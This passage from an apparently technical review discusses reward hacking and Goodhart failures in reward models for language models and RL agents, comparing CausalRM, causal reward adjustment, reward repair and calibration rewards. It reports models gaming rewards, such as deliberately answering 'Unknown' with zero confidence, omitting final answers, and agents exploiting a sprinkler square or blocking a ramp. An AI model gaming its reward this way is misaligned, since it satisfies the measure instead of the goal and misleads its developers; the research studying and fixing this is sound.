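| Pairs ranked correctly, mathematics | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly, new mathematics | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Pairs ranked correctly, dialogue | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Pairs ranked correctly, new dialogue | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Language model's accuracy after training, mathematics | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
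| Language model's accuracy after training, new mathematics | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

Before this training, the language model solved 66.9 percent of the familiar problems and 80.0 percent of the new ones. CausalRM beat the standard reward model by about 6 points, but beat GoalRM by only 1.5 and 1.1 points. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the model trained with CausalRM in 54.8 percent of comparisons, preferred the one trained on the standard reward in 12.1 percent, and judged the rest ties.

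A more direct test changed only the final answers of mathematical solutions. When a wrong answer replaced a correct one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1 percent of cases, compared with 65.0 percent for the standard model. This is good evidence that CausalRM responds more reliably to correctness, which is part of the goal.

It is less clear why it does. Nothing in the training procedure distinguishes a cause of quality from a correlate. The causal numbers hold whatever helps to predict preferences, and the adversary removes anything predictive from the non-causal numbers. If raters tended to prefer long answers, both pressures would move length into the causal numbers.

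One experiment shows why CausalRM's success is odd. Researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred training responses and 20 percent of rejected ones. Always choosing the response with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right 80 percent of the time (0.64 + 0.32/2). A method that keeps whatever predicts preferences should therefore keep the phrase. Yet when 30 percent of test responses contained it at random, CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 70.6 percent, while the standard model's fell by 11.4 points.

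The information limits seem to account for much of the accuracy on this test, which was 66.8 percent without the split and 67.3 percent without the adversary, but 46.0 percent without the two limits. The paper also proves that the true causal factors are recoverable, but the proof assumes data from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and a representation that stays the same across them. The training objective includes no such environments.

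Two comparison methods, ODIN and MMD, require the designer to name the feature to remove. When the experimenters named length, these methods ranked 68.8 and 69.3 percent of familiar mathematical pairs correctly, compared with 67.9 percent for the standard model. Removing length helped only a little, either because length was a small part of the problem or because the methods left some of its influence in place.

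Filtering can also remove part of the goal. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one lowered InfoRM's reward in only 29.1 percent of cases. The language model trained on this reward increasingly left out the required final answer, which probably explains why its accuracy fell below its starting level. A rival group ran InfoRM for this test, though with the recommended settings.

### Averaging over a suspect feature

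In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) use examples of failure to identify which features to remove. They study reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. A search procedure extends several partial solutions, keeps the four with the highest scores and repeats. In one solution, the reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

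The method first trains sparse autoencoders on the reward model's internal activity. These are small networks that express the activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The researchers then label steps by hand, separating wrong steps that received high scores from all other steps, and keep the features whose average activity differs clearly between the two groups.

The last stage is backdoor adjustment, a standard way to estimate the effect of X on Y when a third variable Z influences both. Here X is the reasoning, Y is its score, and Z might be a stock phrase that is common in solutions and that annotators happened to like. The method sets the feature to each of its usual values, recomputes the score each time, and averages the results according to how common each value is:

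adjusted score = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

Suppose 20 percent of steps contain a stock phrase. A flawed step with the phrase scores 0.9 and would score 0.3 without it. A sound step without the phrase scores 0.6 and would score 0.8 with it. The search selects the flawed step. The adjustment averages each step's scores with and without the phrase, weighted by how often the phrase appears. The flawed step then scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the sound one scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64.

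Song and colleagues tried this with two reward models, three language models and two sets of problems. Accuracy was higher with the adjusted reward models than with the unadjusted ones in all 12 combinations. Average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on the easier GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of the wrongly favored steps by about 0.04 on average, while altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

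So the chosen features do matter, but their role as confounders is an assumption of the causal diagram. One group contained only wrong steps and the other contained all the other steps, so a feature typical of hard problems, where mistakes are common, could pass the test without having influenced any annotator.

The language model also stayed fixed, and the search only selected among the steps the model proposed. By Garrabrant's test, a failure that appears under selection alone is not causal Goodhart. A correction taken from causal inference nevertheless improved the results. It is unknown how well the adjusted score would work if a language model were trained on it and could find features the autoencoders had missed.

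### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the wrong feature in the reward and add a correction. The agent trains on r + g, where r is the designer's reward and g is a neural network that assigns a number to each step from one situation to the next. In the traffic example, higher average speed is still rewarded, so g has to make blocking the ramp unattractive.

The procedure trains an agent on the current reward, then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It fits g to the preferences between these runs, then repeats. The fitting step is designed to leave both runs' rewards unchanged when r already ranks a pair correctly, and to favor lowering the worse run's reward when r ranks the pair wrongly.

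The researchers tested this on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment with cost as the proxy, and a small grid world. In the grid world, an agent should water tomatoes but can step onto a sprinkler square that makes them all look watered. Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic and the grid world, 1,521 in insulin treatment and 6,241 in the pandemic. A program, rather than people, generated every preference from the true reward.

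After two corrections, the repaired reward outperformed every alternative in three environments. In the traffic environment, it matched a method that learned a whole reward from preferences. Agents trained on the repaired reward eventually outperformed the reference policy in every environment.

One alternative limited optimization by training the agent on the uncorrected reward with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Correcting the reward worked better, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to a mediocre policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward, and no setting in between solved the problem.

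This experiment is the most direct comparison in this section between changing a reward and limiting optimization, and repairing the reward worked better. But the reference policies were weak by design, and Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with limits when they started from a better reference policy. Repair also used hundreds or thousands of new judgments based on the true reward, while the limit used the true reward only to choose the penalty.

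The result does not favor the causal view over the extremal one either, because collecting judgments where the optimized agent actually goes is also the remedy under the extremal view. The choice of what to compare the agent's runs with matters too. A rival method compared only the current agent's runs with each other, and in the grid world these all led to the sprinkler. It learned to value the tomatoes on the way there but learned nothing about the other tomatoes.

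Discarding the designer's reward and learning a new one from comparisons can replace one wrong feature with another. In the grid world, a reward learned from scratch with 1,800 comparisons no longer depended on whether tomatoes looked watered. But it was given for entering any square with a tomato, and the agent stayed on one of them. The true reward was given only for the first visit.

Repaired rewards can still fail under longer training. The traffic and pandemic agents did as well or better when trained for longer on the repaired reward, but the insulin agent eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new agent for about as long as the agents trained during the repair, which also limits optimization.

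### Scoring confidence against correctness

A designer can also keep a correlate in the reward and tie its value to the goal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did this for stated confidence. A language model answers a question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. One of their rewards, which they call Brier-1, pays

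1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its chance of being right, p. Suppose that chance is 60 percent. Stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 0.9 gives 0.27, and stating near-certainty gives about 0.20. If the model learns enough to be right 80 percent of the time, stating 0.8 gives an average of 0.64. A reward for confident wording alone would have been highest for near-certainty in both cases.

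The extra reward for being correct is essential. Without it, the reward is −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. A model that has a 0.6 chance of being correct and reports this honestly gets an expected reward of −0.24. It can do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence near 0, for an expected reward near 0. This reward measures calibration correctly, but the designer also wanted correct answers.

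A reward can include correctness but give it too little weight. Brier-2 doubles the two squared penalties, so the expected reward for an honest model with probability p of being correct is p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward. Log-1 uses logarithmic penalties, and giving up gets a higher reward than trying when the probability is below about 0.65.

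Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on questions about supplied texts after the researchers removed two sources at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Calibration only (squared penalty) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

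With Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the formula. Some models trained on such rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Brier-1 kept accuracy close to that of the correctness reward. On a set of mathematics problems, the model trained with Brier-1 also stated well-calibrated confidence, while the one trained with the correctness reward was overconfident.

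The formulas don't predict every result. On that same set of mathematics problems, Brier-2 lowered accuracy by less than half a point at every difficulty, so the model did not exploit the reward, although it could have. On a harder set, a different reward that never makes giving up worthwhile still reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53.1 to 33.1 percent.

These rewards also require knowing the correct answers, and developers who reward certainty often don't know them. Scoring confidence against correctness is therefore a good fix only where answers are easy to check.

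### What penalties and fresh data achieve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping training early. The penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. In the programming runs that rewarded certainty, a small penalty likewise slowed the decline without stopping it.

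Stopping early still helps if the goal rises before it falls. In the formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), d is the square root of the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and falls to zero when d is about 7.4. A gain of 1.36 is therefore the most that any limit on optimization can achieve on that curve.

Fresh data changes the curve. Suppose developers divide the same distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, with α and β staying the same and the distances adding up. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

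d(α − β log d + β log k).

With four rounds, the gain at d = 7.4 is about 5.1 instead of zero. The new term, βd log k, offsets only the part of the loss that β describes. The regressional part, which is in α, remains no matter how often the developers collect data. The formula also can't hold for very large k, because the gain it predicts grows without limit as k increases.

Fresh comparisons can fix causal failures as well as extremal ones, so a failure that fresh data fixes was not necessarily extremal. If a model has learned to pad its answers, the new data will contain padded answers that raters dislike, and the next reward model can learn that length alone does not make an answer better.

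### Why a successful repair does not settle the cause

Removing one correlate also leaves the others in place. By Miller and colleagues' reasoning, an agent that can no longer gain from length will turn to the next feature that is easiest to exploit, perhaps formatting or a firm tone. Removing a feature may therefore fail even if it was correctly identified as a problem. CausalRM is meant to avoid this by not naming any feature, but its tests for bias covered only length and one planted phrase.

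A repair may also work for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis behind it. Song and colleagues added hand-labeled mistakes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added preferences based on the true reward, and Tan and colleagues used correct answers. All of these add information about the goal, which should help whether the original failure was causal, extremal or due to noise. CausalRM is the exception, because it was trained on the same preferences as the methods it was compared with, and it did slightly better than the best of them.

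A fairer experiment would give both remedies the same information. One group of models would train on a reward with length removed, and another on the original reward with penalties of various strengths to limit optimization. If no penalty worked as well as removing length, and padding ordinary answers never improved them, that would be good evidence that the failure is causal Goodhart.
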